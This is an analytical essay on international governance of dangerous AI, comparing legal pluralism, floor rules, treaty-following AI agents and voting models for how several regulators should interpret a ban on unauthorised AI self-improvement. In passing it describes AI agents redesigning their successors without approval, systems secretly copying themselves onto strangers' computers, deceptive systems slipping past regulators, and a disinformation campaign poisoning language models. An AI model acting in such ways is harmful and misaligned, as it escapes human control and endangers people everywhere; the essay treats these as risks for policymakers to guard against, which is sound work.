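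Under the Scher draft, the two states with the most advanced AI companies would settle disputes about a ban that applied to everyone, which is the kind of arrangement that worries these writers. Under a pluralist arrangement, a Brazilian court or an Indian regulator could publish its own reading of the ban, and campaigners could cite it against a lax ruling by the Council.

But a ruling in Brasília does not stop a training run in Texas. Krisch notes a similar difficulty in work by Balakrishnan Rajagopal, who found that Indian activists had more room to manoeuvre because they could appeal to several legal orders, but that a victory in one did not necessarily carry over to another. Krisch also accepts that the weak sometimes do better under a constitution, because the strong make promises to win acceptance and may later be bound by them. He thinks pluralism has the advantage when the imbalance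 of power behind a proposed constitution is great, and that it probably is at the global level. His judgement is reasonable as to who gets heard, but it is less helpful to people who need a dangerous project stopped quickly.

### A final interpreter who can be wrong

Stith argues that a final interpreter of the law would be safe only if it were infallible, or nearly so. Somebody has to enforce the law, and whoever has the final say over its meaning can in practice replace it with something else. Stith compares this requirement with the Catholic doctrine of papal infallibility and notes that hardly anyone believes the Holy Spirit guides constitutional courts. The US Supreme Court has sometimes overruled itself, so one of its two rulings must have been wrong.

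Stith doubts that legal expertise settles much in hard cases, since it can supply more arguments on each side without making the choice clearer. This counts against defending final interpreters on the grounds that experts make fewer mistakes than anyone else. He also thinks that finality makes errors harder to correct. Once a ruling binds everyone, later judges interpret the ruling and gradually lose sight of the original text, much as a message gets lost when people whisper it down a line. Lower courts must follow the ruling even if they disagree with it, so few litigants bother to challenge it and the highest court seldom hears that it was wrong.

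A final interpreter could erode the ban on unauthorised self-improvement through a series of rulings, each only slightly different from the one before. It might first rule that a research director's signed document is explicit authorisation. A year later, it might hold that a company-wide policy is close enough to a signed document, and after that accept a setting that the engineers left switched on. At that point nobody has approved the self-improvement, but no regulator has the authority to go back to the treaty and say so.

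Stith worries most about courts that enforce constitutional goals such as housing or safe employment, because a judge who must decide which measures would be effective has far more discretion than one who enforces a list of forbidden acts. A red line forbids an act, so its final interpreter should have less room for abuse than the courts he criticises.

That protection disappears if the interpreter reads the prohibition as a goal. Stith imagines three starving men in a lifeboat who kill and eat a fourth. A court that read the ban on killing as an instruction to save as many lives as possible could approve of the killing. Similarly, a regulator that read a ban on self-improving AI as an instruction to make AI safer could let an agent redesign itself without supervision because its developer expected a safer model. Reading the word "itself" in light of the ban's purpose can close a loophole,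 as the stricter regulator in the earlier example argued, but it can also create exceptions like this one.

### Separate fields or mutual review

One of Stith's two remedies, which he calls separation of powers, gives each interpreter the last word in its own field. The French Constitutional Council and Council of State work this way, and so do the fifty American state supreme courts, each of which is final on its own state's law. An AI treaty might let an international body decide what states owe one another and let national courts decide what counts as a crime. Dividing authority limits the reach of any one mistake, but Stith concedes that it leaves people subject to several final interpreters, each of which can be wrong in its own field.

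Stith prefers mutual review, or checks and balances, in which public bodies may refuse to cooperate with a reading they consider clearly mistaken. His model is Abraham Lincoln's response to the Supreme Court's Dred Scott decision, which had struck down a federal law restricting slavery. Lincoln accepted the judgment as it applied to the parties, but denied that it bound Congress or the president in later cases. Stith favors this arrangement mainly because a court that needs other people's cooperation has to persuade them that it has read the text correctly, so even a cynical judge must argue from the text.

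The drawback of having many interpreters is paralysis. For a time after the French Revolution, a lower court could reject the high court's interpretation every time a case came back, so a dispute could continue indefinitely. France eventually required lower courts to accept the high court's interpretation the second time a case was returned. Stith suggests limiting review to flagrant errors on important questions, or treating it as a right that other bodies need not use.

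Whether paralysis helps or harms an AI ban depends on which action needs agreement. If two authorities must both approve a training run, disagreement prevents it. If both must agree to shut down a running system, disagreement keeps it running. Stith was mainly thinking about unlawful action by governments, where a stalemate is often the safer outcome. With an AI ban, the danger usually comes from a company, and the government has to act to stop it.

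Krisch also appeals to checks and balances, but he applies the idea to whole political communities. National governments are closer to their voters but neglect outsiders affected by their decisions. Global institutions can include those outsiders but have much weaker democratic procedures. Since neither has a clearly better claim to the final say, he would give it to neither and let each challenge the other's decisions.

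Krisch would not give the participants vetoes, because there are so many of them that vetoes would block nearly everything. Decisions would stay open to challenge until the parties settled them, perhaps only provisionally. He does not specify what happens in the meantime. That gap is often tolerable in a trade dispute, but if one government has authorised a dangerous training run and its neighbours can only contest the decision, the run will probably go ahead. Giving the neighbours a veto would solve that problem but abandon a central feature of his proposal. Either version would also offer less protection if the checkers tended to make the same mistakes.

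### Public autonomy

Krisch does not think the benefits of pluralism, such as learning, contestation and mutual checks, can settle who should hold authority. He gives most weight to an argument from public autonomy, the right of people to make the rules they live under. Liberal and republican theorists broadly accept that right. Krisch reasons that if people may choose the terms of their political association, they must also have some say in whom they associate with. National borders used to settle this question in advance, which made it easy to overlook. Because so much decision-making now takes place beyond the state, he thinks theorists can no longer use abstract principles to assign each issue to its proper level, as Held does, and must look at where people's loyalties lie.

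The polls Krisch cites suggest that those loyalties are divided. In a 2003 European survey, 54 per cent of respondents saw themselves as Europeans as well as citizens of their own country, though most people still put their country first. A 2007 poll in sixteen countries asked whether the respondent's government should be more willing to take decisions within the UN, even if it sometimes had to accept a policy that was not its first choice. Support ranged from 26 to 78 per cent, and supporters outnumbered opponents in ten countries. Krisch warns against reading too much into such figures, and takes them to show only that an order with no supreme level fits people's divided allegiances better than either a world constitution or a return to national supremacy.

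He does not conclude that every authority deserves equal respect. A political community has to explain how it takes account of both the outsiders its decisions affect and its own members' wish to pursue their own goals. One of his examples of failure is the Financial Action Task Force, a small club of governments that enforces its money-laundering standards against countries outside it.

This condition matters a great deal for AI, though Krisch was not writing about it. The residents of a country that permits social scoring by AI have a strong claim to decide the matter themselves. A government that permits self-replicating systems has a much weaker claim, because the people it endangers elsewhere had no part in the decision. By Krisch's standard, its reading of the ban would deserve little deference from other states. A government that adopts a stricter reading must also answer to outsiders,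 since it may deny them useful technology. Public autonomy therefore supports local interpretation of many AI rules, but least for the bans that guard against harm to everyone. What states and their publics would accept is a separate question.

### Pluralist proposals for AI

None of these legal writers was discussing catastrophic or irreversible harm of the kind at issue here. Cover wrote about American courts and Stith about constitutional ones. Krisch's cases include sanctions, financial regulation and trade in genetically modified food. The closest is climate change, where he is noticeably more willing to defer to a global body. He suggests that the Kyoto Protocol might deserve a high degree of tolerance from states, and perhaps their compliance, because the problem needs a global solution that includes everyone.

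In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that governments license private organisations to write safety and security standards for advanced AI and audit developers against them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. A private body could withdraw the certificate from a developer that broke its standards, and the government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored such breaches.

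Competition between these bodies might produce better tests than a ministry would, much as Sabel hopes. It might also reward the body that demanded least of its customers, which is the problem Hershkoff and Norris found in the courts. Ball relies on the licensing authority to prevent this. Several private bodies would interpret the standards, and one public body would judge whether they had been too lax. This public check makes the scheme less pluralist than it first appears, and probably safer.

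Ball's plan covers the most capable models, but it is poorly suited to enforcing a red line. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer can stay outside it and break an absolute ban. Protection from lawsuits is also a weak incentive to join when the harm would destroy the company or leave no functioning court to hear the claim. Krisch's argument from public autonomy gives private regulators little help either. He thinks they easily fall short because companies often write the rules without wider participation, though he finds the claim of the Forest Stewardship Council more plausible, which includes businesses, civil society groups and state representatives in its decisions.

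Cameron Kerry and colleagues at the Brookings Institution argued in *Network Architecture for Global AI Policy* (2025) for a network of governments and other organisations rather than one central institution. Their case is about AI policy in general, from technical standards to research cooperation. One body could be unfit to govern all of that and still be the right one to decide what "replicate" means in a single treaty article.

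### Conflicts without a referee

The political theorist Turkuler Isiksel objects that pluralism offers too little guidance on how to resolve conflicts between legal systems. Krisch can explain why two authorities both deserve respect, but a company that receives contradictory orders from them still has to choose between them. If a regulator in one country orders it to delete a model and a court in another orders it to preserve the model as evidence, its engineers can't work out which order to follow from the fact that both authorities deserve respect.

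Krisch's closest answer comes from conflict of laws, the branch of law that deals with disputes involving more than one country. Each legal order would set its own terms for recognising the decisions of others. The European Union, for instance, could announce that it will accept another country's approval of an AI agent only if a named person has reviewed each change. Published terms would give companies some guidance, but two legal orders could still adopt incompatible terms, and Krisch expects that they sometimes will.

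On stability, he argues that critics compare pluralism with an ideal constitution that a divided world could not have. Even a working constitution cannot settle a dispute if one side does not accept its rules. In the 1980s and 1990s, Canada's federal government claimed the right to set the rules for any secession, but Quebec rejected the claim, and pressing it only antagonised the province further.

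Krisch goes further and argues that leaving open who has final authority can make a legal order more stable. In his study of European human rights law, national courts and the European Court of Human Rights never fully agreed on who is supreme. He argues that because neither side had to concede the principle, they could reach pragmatic settlements that let a fragile institution gradually grow stronger. On legal certainty, he points out that the highest courts' rulings on contested principles are hard to predict even within one country. People mostly know what to expect because institutions follow settled habits, which can form without a hierarchy.

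These are good replies for human rights law, where courts have had decades to reach an accommodation. They work less well for a new ban on a fast-moving technology, since companies and inspectors have no settled habits to rely on yet. Quebec and Ottawa could also leave their disagreement open for years and still settle it later, but two governments that disagree about whether an AI agent may build its successor will lose that chance if one allows it and nobody can control the result.

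## Proposals for one fixed limit applied by many bodies

Krisch argued against a constitutionalism in which one legal framework ranks every authority. Daniel Halberstam thinks this version is too easy to argue against. In *LJIL Symposium Vol 25-2*, an online discussion of Krisch's book, he accepts that nobody is likely to build such a framework for the whole world. But he points out that Krisch's pluralism is only slightly better in most of the comparisons, and that the overall case for it looks "relatively" strong only because the alternative is so rigid.

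Halberstam's alternative is constitutional pluralism, which he also calls constitutional heterarchy. Several legal systems each claim the final say and none ranks above the others, but each system's constitution commits it to recognising the others and giving their claims some weight. Their officials also share what he calls a "grammar of legitimacy", meaning that when they dispute who should decide, they use arguments the other side can understand and has reason to take seriously. He thinks the European Union and the United Nations have this kind of relationship when they clash over sanctions, but the United States and Egypt do not when American competition law is applied to conduct abroad. Halberstam thinks Krisch's account misses this difference because it treats both clashes as equally governed by politics.

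If two regulators disagreed about whether a ban on self-improving AI covers successor models, this arrangement would require the laxer one to explain why its reading respected the shared ban, and its own courts might enforce that duty. Still, neither regulator would have to give way, since Halberstam wants no single arbiter. He also says that the connections he describes do not exist everywhere. They are stronger within Europe than between the United States and China, where an AI treaty would need them most. The treaty itself would probably have to create them, for instance by requiring each party to give a reasoned response to the other's rulings.

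Anne Peters puts more trust in procedure. In *The refinement of international law* (2017), she proposes to "bury the f-word", meaning fragmentation. Courts and tribunals have developed techniques for fitting the subfields of international law together, many of them borrowed from the EU's efforts to coordinate its law with its members' law. One of her examples is a dispute over water services in Buenos Aires. A Spanish consortium, Urbaser, lost its concession and took Argentina to investment arbitration. Argentina brought a human rights counterclaim, and for the first time an investment tribunal examined such a claim on its merits, which required the arbitrators to consider law from outside their own field.

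Peters argues that these techniques make room for contest, including political contest, and calls the result "procedural constitutionalization". She does not expect them to end disagreement. Her account of where conflicts come from also explains why better drafting would not be enough. States that can't agree often leave a text open on purpose and pass the problem to whoever applies it. Each body then tends to favour the aims of the regime it knows best, and actual conflicts normally appear only in a concrete case.

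An AI treaty could require a regulator to notify the others before approving a disputed project, to publish its reasons and to respond to objections. This would give regulators an orderly way to discuss their disagreements. But the discussion might last six months, and an AI agent could finish redesigning its successor in that time, so the procedure also needs a rule for what happens until the discussion ends.

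### How much to centralise

In *Recovering the Social Value of Jurisdictional Redundancy*, Lahav (2008) defends overlapping litigation in American civil procedure on much the same grounds as Cover, but she does not want it everywhere. To choose between one forum and several, she asks judges and policymakers to consider the depth and kind of the underlying disagreement, the harm inconsistency would do, and the part political power plays in the litigation.

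The test gives different results for different parts of the self-improvement ban. Informed people disagree in good faith about what counts as "explicit" authorisation, which is a reason to hear from several bodies before settling on a definition. They disagree much less about a system that secretly copies itself onto strangers' computers, so little would be lost by defining that part centrally.

The harm from inconsistent rules depends on whether a country is stricter or laxer than others. A country that requires more human review mainly inconveniences companies, which must comply with two rules, whereas one that requires none endangers everyone.

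Political power is the hardest of Lahav's factors to apply. The corporate tactics described in the Jotwell review are a reason not to let a developer choose its regulator, but a council run by the two leading AI powers would also face political pressure. A reasonable response is to centralise the minimum requirement and make it hard for the central body to weaken.

Fitzpatrick (2021), in *Many Minds, Many MDL Judges*, argues against having many bodies find the facts while one decides the law. The paper concerns multidistrict litigation, in which American federal courts gather many similar cases before one judge. Francis McGovern had long argued for spreading the fact-finding, for example by trying a sample of the cases before juries, and Fitzpatrick thinks decentralisation is just as good for the legal rulings. That is plausible for lawsuits over past injuries, since judges can compare several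 answers before the law settles. Several bodies could likewise offer readings of an AI ban, but it would be dangerous to let the most permissive reading take effect while they compare them.

### Central limits on catastrophe

Early proposals for international AI governance tended to favour a single agency. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI suggested a body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and António Guterres supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the search for one institution had faded within a year. It predicted a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge, like the treaties, funds, scientific panels and city networks that deal with climate change.

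The Carnegie paper gave practical reasons for having several institutions. They could take on different jobs, their membership could vary with the issue, and work could begin without a treaty. The paper also warned of gaps, incoherence and forum shopping, and urged countries to agree on shared principles early. It expected several arrangements rather than one even for preparing for existential risks, which was among the jobs it listed.

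More recent work treats catastrophe as an exception. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some advanced AI systems now hold power of their own, alongside people, states and companies. It proposes dividing authority over these systems roughly as James Madison divided it in the American constitution. Central institutions would guard against catastrophic risks and dangerous concentrations of power. Local ones would allow experimentation, and communities could veto AI deployments in their area. Globally, states would coordinate on existential risks, basic rights and technical compatibility, and otherwise keep their own policies. The paper considers full uniformity politically infeasible and also unwise, because it would end the learning that comes from trying different approaches.

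Under their proposal, authority might shift temporarily to the centre when capabilities advance quickly and create risks for the whole system, and it would shift back when rules become too rigid. They suggest agreeing in advance on the conditions that trigger each shift. They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall, so they want the central bodies to be small and have real authority.

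A local veto would do little to prevent the danger in the self-improvement example. A city can refuse to let a finished model run its services, but the risky step comes earlier, while the agent is building that model in someone else's data centre. The examples of forbidden domains in *The Digital Gorilla*, such as criminal sentencing and asylum decisions, are also mostly about reserving for humans the decisions that humans should make. A ban on uncontrolled self-improvement would need to apply wherever the training happened.

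### The floor rule

A floor rule provides such a limit by setting an agreed minimum that local bodies may tighten but never loosen. Suppose the treaty says that an agent may work on a company's next model only under a written approval that lists the permitted kinds of change and expires after three months. The research director's January document, which allowed any change the agent found useful, would then not qualify in any country. One government could also require engineers to review all changes to the training method, and another could forbid agents from writing training code.

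A floor addresses much of the safety case for a final interpreter because it rules out lax readings that put everyone at risk, while still letting countries adopt different rules above it. It also eases mutual suspicion. A government with stricter rules may still worry about falling behind, but it knows how permissive its rivals may lawfully be, and inspectors can check every country against the same minimum.

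The rule assumes that people can tell which of two requirements is stricter. Requiring an engineer to sign off every change may catch fewer harmful changes than a requirement that sounds less strict, as in the earlier example of the two countries. A regulator might replace the three-month limit with such a sign-off and claim to have raised the standard. The treaty should therefore let local bodies add requirements to the floor but not replace any part of it.

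A floor also does not prevent wrongful bans. A government could forbid harmless research to protect its own companies and call this caution. A ceiling would prevent that, but the closer it came to the floor, the less local bodies could decide.

### Agents that read the treaty themselves

AI agents may soon be among those applying the fixed limit. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose that states build agents that follow instructions except where doing so would violate a named treaty. They focus on agents that governments deploy, though they suggest that a treaty could oblige states to impose the same design on companies. One agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, and it would have to interpret the treaty whenever a decision came close to violating it.

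By default, the agent would interpret the treaty under the ordinary international rules, which are based on the normal meaning of the words in their context and the treaty's purpose. Its conclusion would bind only the agent itself, not any state, court or other agent.

The difficulty comes when several readings are acceptable. A neutral judge would look for the best one, whereas a government's lawyer may settle for a defensible one that suits the client. Maas and Olasunkanmi see the appeal of the judge's approach, since it would make every party's agents behave alike, but they doubt that states would want agents that ignored their interests. They suggest that states might accept small differences as long as every agent complied with the core of the rule. That arrangement would be close to a floor rule for machines.

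That tolerance is riskier for a ban on self-improvement, because the agent would be choosing among interpretations of a limit on its own development. Other states might not notice a lenient interpretation for some time. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that a breach inside a state's own networks, such as the forbidden use of agents to automate AI research, could take much longer to discover than a failure to deliver promised technology.

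Outsiders might also corrupt the agents' sources. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite studies of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and accounts that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false narratives at least a third of the time. Interpreters are supposed to consult the record of how governments have applied a treaty, and a similar campaign could falsify that record. One precaution would be to let agents rely only on authenticated records.

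Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest that the treaty could name a court or arbitral body as its authoritative interpreter. That body could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, and the agents would follow its decisions, so even a scheme with a vast number of machine interpreters may end up with one human tribunal above them. They acknowledge that the tribunal might depart from what the states had agreed and cause some of them to leave the treaty. At the World Trade Organization, the dispute panels and Appellate Body came to play a large part in interpretation even though the founding agreement had reserved that role for the member states' representatives.

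### Who decides where the floor lies

Each of these compromises depends on a boundary. If catastrophic risks belong to the centre and everything else to local bodies, somebody has to decide which risks are catastrophic. Suppose a company lets an agent redesign a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. One regulator calls the model a narrow scientific tool and treats the project as a local matter. Another believes the agent's methods would work equally well on general-purpose models and says the central limit applies. Unless one body can settle the question for everyone, the project may go ahead under the laxer view, but a body with that power would still be a final interpreter of the treaty.

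The problem remains even without the word "catastrophic". A regulator could follow the floor's exact wording and still accept an approval that listed only one kind of change, "anything that improves performance".

The best reply is for negotiators to agree in advance on a short list of prohibited conduct, such as unreviewed changes by an agent to its successor's training method, so that nobody has to judge later whether the conduct is catastrophic. Negotiators would make that judgment themselves, before any particular company had a project at stake. International law lets treaty parties give words a special meaning, and Maas and Olasunkanmi mention "self-replication" as a term that parties might define this way.

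Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise that lists have weaknesses. No text can cover every contingency, and a longer one may contain more ambiguities. An agent given specific limits without a clear statement of their purpose may find ways around them. The list would also miss dangers that nobody had foreseen, leaving those to local regulators by default. Making additions easy and removals hard would be safer.

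If the parties dispute whether the list covers a case, the treaty could require the stricter reading until they settle it. Peters's kind of orderly contest needs an interim rule like this. If a recognised regulator gave reasons for thinking that the floor covered the protein project, the company would have to stop the agent's work until the dispute was settled. If the regulator turned out to be wrong, the work would have been delayed, but a delay is usually easier to repair than a loss of control.

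Governments could abuse the presumption by objecting to every project of a foreign competitor. Requiring evidence would help, and so might penalties for baseless objections. A time limit on the pause would be of limited use, because the company could simply wait for it to expire. But if the pause never ended, the objecting government would have little reason to settle, so some panel would need the power to end it.

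The objection succeeds to that extent, because the panel would be the final interpreter on one question. But its power would be much narrower than the Council's in the Scher draft. The panel could release a project from a pause but could not rewrite the list, and if its members failed to agree, the stricter reading would stay in force. Deadlock would therefore lead to wrongful bans, whereas in the Scher draft it tends to lead to wrongful permissions.

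Even so, stopping is not always the cautious choice. If a self-replicating system had already escaped, engineers might need a defensive agent that could rapidly improve itself to find the copies. The stricter reading would stop that agent too. Negotiators could write an exception for defensive systems into the list, but then any company that wanted to avoid the ban would have a good reason to call its agent defensive.

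## When several interpreters reduce the chance of a fatal error

The number of interpreters matters less than how their rulings combine. Suppose five regulators have authority to interpret a ban on unauthorised self-improvement. Adding more regulators makes a dangerous project more likely to be stopped if the treaty lets any one of them halt a disputed project, but more likely to go ahead if the company needs approval from only one.

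*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models a simple version of this for business projects. It assumes that anyone who judges projects will sometimes accept a bad one and reject a good one. In a polyarchy, two firms judge separately, and a project that one rejects can go to the other, which makes it an any-permit rule. In a hierarchy, a project has to pass two bureaus in turn. Despite the name, neither bureau is a final interpreter, and the hierarchy is an any-veto rule. If each judge accepts a given project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and also more bad ones.

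The same reasoning works for any number of interpreters. Let p be the chance that one interpreter wrongly permits a dangerous system, and suppose for now that N interpreters make their mistakes independently. Under an any-permit rule, the chance of a wrongful permission is 1 − (1 − p)^N, because the system gets through unless everyone refuses it. Under an any-veto rule, it is p^N, because everyone has to make the mistake. If q is the chance that one interpreter wrongly refuses a safe system, the chance of a wrongful ban is q^N under any-permit and 1 − (1 − q)^N under any-veto. For five interpreters with p = q = 0.1, the results are as follows.

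| Rule | Dangerous system allowed | Safe system refused |
|---|---|---|
| One interpreter decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five may permit | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must approve | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Four of five must approve | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| Any one of five may veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Five interpreters can therefore be four times as dangerous as one or ten thousand times safer, depending on how their judgments are combined. Both a majority vote and a vote that needs four of the five make fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single interpreter.

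A country can have an any-permit rule without issuing permits. Sah and Stiglitz point out that accepting a project if either judge approves is the same as accepting it unless both object. So if AI work is lawful until all the regulators agree to stop it, one tolerant regulator is enough to keep it going. They also note that the any-permit arrangement needs no communication, whereas a judge with a veto has to tell the others what it has refused. Regulators who don't coordinate will therefore tend to end up with an any-permit rule.

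### How much weight one refusal deserves

An any-veto rule blocks many safe projects if most projects are safe. Suppose 1,000 companies each submit a project and ten of the projects are dangerous. A single interpreter would on average allow one dangerous project and refuse 99 safe ones. Five interpreters with vetoes would almost never allow a dangerous project, but they would refuse about 405 safe ones.

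Whether the any-veto rule is worthwhile depends on L, the cost of a wrongful permission divided by the cost of a wrongful ban. If one case in 100 is dangerous, the expected cost per case, in units of one wrongful ban, is 0.01 × 0.1 × L + 0.99 × 0.1 under a single interpreter and 0.01 × 0.00001 × L + 0.99 × 0.40951 under any-veto. Any-veto has the lower expected cost only if L is greater than about 306. If wrongly stopping a safe project costs $100 million, a wrongful permission would have to cost more than about $31 billion. If one case in ten were dangerous, the threshold for L would fall to about 28.

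But a single interpreter is a weak basis for comparison, since a majority vote makes both kinds of error less often. Sah and Stiglitz suggest a better comparison, based on what to do with a project that gets mixed reviews. In the example, the odds that a project is safe start at 99 to 1. Each approval multiplies those odds by nine, and each refusal divides them by nine. If three interpreters approve and two refuse, the odds are 891 to 1. If four approve and one refuses, they are about 72,000 to 1. A lone refusal should therefore prevail only if a wrongful permission costs more than 72,000 times as much as a wrongful ban. If the ban costs $100 million, the permission would have to cost over $7 trillion.

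A cyberattack that caused a two-week regional blackout would probably fall well below that figure, while permanent loss of human control over AI would exceed it on almost any valuation. The any-veto rule therefore makes sense for the few prohibitions that guard against irreversible catastrophe, but a supermajority rule would work better for most others.

A high refusal rate can also weaken a ban. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman observes that the most dedicated workers are the ones who bypass security measures that get in their way, for instance by propping open locked doors with waste baskets. Engineers who expect a regulator to refuse two in five safe projects have a strong incentive to describe their work as something the ban does not cover.

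### The most lenient regulator

Forum shopping can create an any-permit rule that no negotiator wanted. Suppose four regulators each miss 5 per cent of dangerous projects and a fifth misses 30 per cent, so that the average is still 10 per cent. If every company has to apply to its home regulator, and companies are spread evenly, a tenth of the dangerous projects get through. If companies can choose where to apply, they go to the lenient regulator and 30 per cent get through. If they can also try the other four after a refusal, the figure rises to 43 per cent. It could be higher in practice, since companies can learn from each refusal how to rewrite their applications. Forum shopping endangers everyone only where the harm crosses borders, as it would with a self-replicating system.

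Cihon and colleagues note that success at forum shopping depends on power, and that the United States has led most successful moves from one international forum to another. Developed countries resisted efforts to handle intellectual property in a UN trade body and eventually moved the subject to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Weaker players can sometimes do the same. Campaigners frustrated by slow talks on autonomous weapons threatened to take the issue elsewhere, as campaigners against landmines had done. Under an any-veto rule, forum shopping benefits a project's opponents, and a company could try to block a competitor by complaining to the most suspicious regulator.

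Something similar happens even if nobody shops for a permissive interpreter and everybody means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the other releases the particles and cools the planet. They call this the unilateralist's curse: when any member of a group can act alone, the group will act too often, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

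In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a project has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x, an agent wrongly thinks a harmful project is worthwhile with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of N agents makes this mistake is given by the any-permit formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the project is worth −1, the chance is about 50 per cent with only four agents. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the reverse side of Condorcet's jury theorem. As a group grows, the average of its independent estimates tends towards the true value, but the highest estimate moves further above it.

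In the model, p falls as a project gets worse, so five agents will often go ahead with something mildly harmful but rarely with something terrible. This is somewhat reassuring, but it may not carry over to AI. A regulator may have plenty of evidence that an AI agent is useful and hardly any about the small chance that it will escape control, so a project that is terrible on balance could look excellent.

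Interpreters who know about the curse can correct for it. In one version of the model, each of two agents should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, rather than above zero, and each of four agents only if it is above 1. Sah and Stiglitz found something related thirty years earlier: firms in a polyarchy set stricter standards than bureaus in a hierarchy, because nobody will recheck their decisions and some of the projects they see have already failed screening elsewhere. In one of their examples, these stricter standards make the polyarchy the better system when bad projects outnumber good ones.

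That is the best theoretical defence of an any-permit system, but it applies poorly to catastrophic risks. In the example, a bad project loses only as much as a good one gains. The firms also bear their own losses, whereas a regulator that attracts companies with easy approvals may bear very little of the harm. Sah and Stiglitz also consider letting firms label the projects they reject, so that the next firm can apply a different standard. A treaty could usefully borrow this idea by making regulators publish their refusals, which would take little effort.

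Bostrom and colleagues also propose that agents defer to a majority vote, or to existing laws where these prevent unilateral action. They warn that deferring to national law can move the problem from individual agents to countries, since the most optimistic country will allow the project. A treaty that let each government interpret the ban for itself would create the same problem.

Critics of Bostrom and colleagues reply that independent action has often been good for the world, and one forum post is titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. They answer that people in the past were often too deferential, so the curse may have offset that bias. Companies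 racing to build more capable AI are under pressure to go ahead, so they have much less of that bias to offset. The reverse of the curse can also happen, when one pessimist spoils something valuable, and adopting an any-veto rule means deliberately accepting that risk.

### Mistakes that interpreters share

The figure of 0.001 per cent for five vetoes assumes that the interpreters make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in 20 per cent of cases a shared cause leads all five to the same ruling, which is wrong a tenth of the time. The chance of a wrongful permission under any-veto is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.00001, or about 2 per cent. That is a fifth of the chance with a single interpreter, but two thousand times the chance if all mistakes were independent.

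Extra interpreters then quickly stop helping. With two, such as the American and Chinese inspectors in the Scher draft, the chance of a wrongful permission is 2.8 per cent. With three it is 2.1 per cent, and adding more cannot bring it below 2 per cent. But the chance of a wrongful ban rises from 17 per cent with two interpreters to 24 per cent with three and 35 per cent with five. Removing half of the shared cases would reduce the chance of a wrongful permission far more than adding a sixth interpreter.

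Software engineers have tested how far they can rely on independence. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer compares the results. The Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if they disagreed, which is an any-veto rule with a safe fallback. Other systems follow the majority result. For both kinds of system, engineers had assumed that separately written programs would seldom fail on the same input.

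Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the universities of Virginia and California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

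Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs two or more failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so chance could not explain it. The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them. Four programs, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding made their answers wrong in borderline cases.

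Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that redundancy helped a good deal, though much less than theory had predicted. In a randomly chosen group of three programs, at least two would have failed together on about 37 inputs in a million, while an average program working alone failed on about 700. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for the group would have been about one. Knight and Leveson did not claim that redundancy fails, though people sometimes cite their experiment as proof that it does.

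They also stressed that they had studied one small application. Some supporters of the method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce shared failures. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that the subject is topical again now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply.

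One of Knight and Leveson's explanations matters especially for regulators. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people get them wrong without copying anyone. Suppose nine in ten dangerous AI systems are fairly easy to recognise, and each interpreter misses 5 per cent of them. The tenth is deceptive, and each interpreter misses it 55 per cent of the time. The average error rate is still 10 per cent. Yet even if the interpreters never communicate, the chance that all five miss a dangerous system is about 0.5 per cent, which is 500 times what it would be if every system were equally hard to recognise.

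Regulators cannot easily check whether interpreters' errors are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures have to be extremely rare. Regulators who want an almost negligible chance of catastrophe face the same limit, because they would have to observe far more near-disasters than anyone would tolerate.

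### How independent AI interpreters would be

Five regulators could have separate laws, budgets and staff and still all make the same mistake. Many rules let developers assess themselves, so all five might start from the same company report. If the report left out an experiment in which the agent copied itself, none would know to ask about it. Few organisations can test frontier models, so the regulators might also share an evaluator. Aviation authorities had a similar problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, when many relied on a single American certification.

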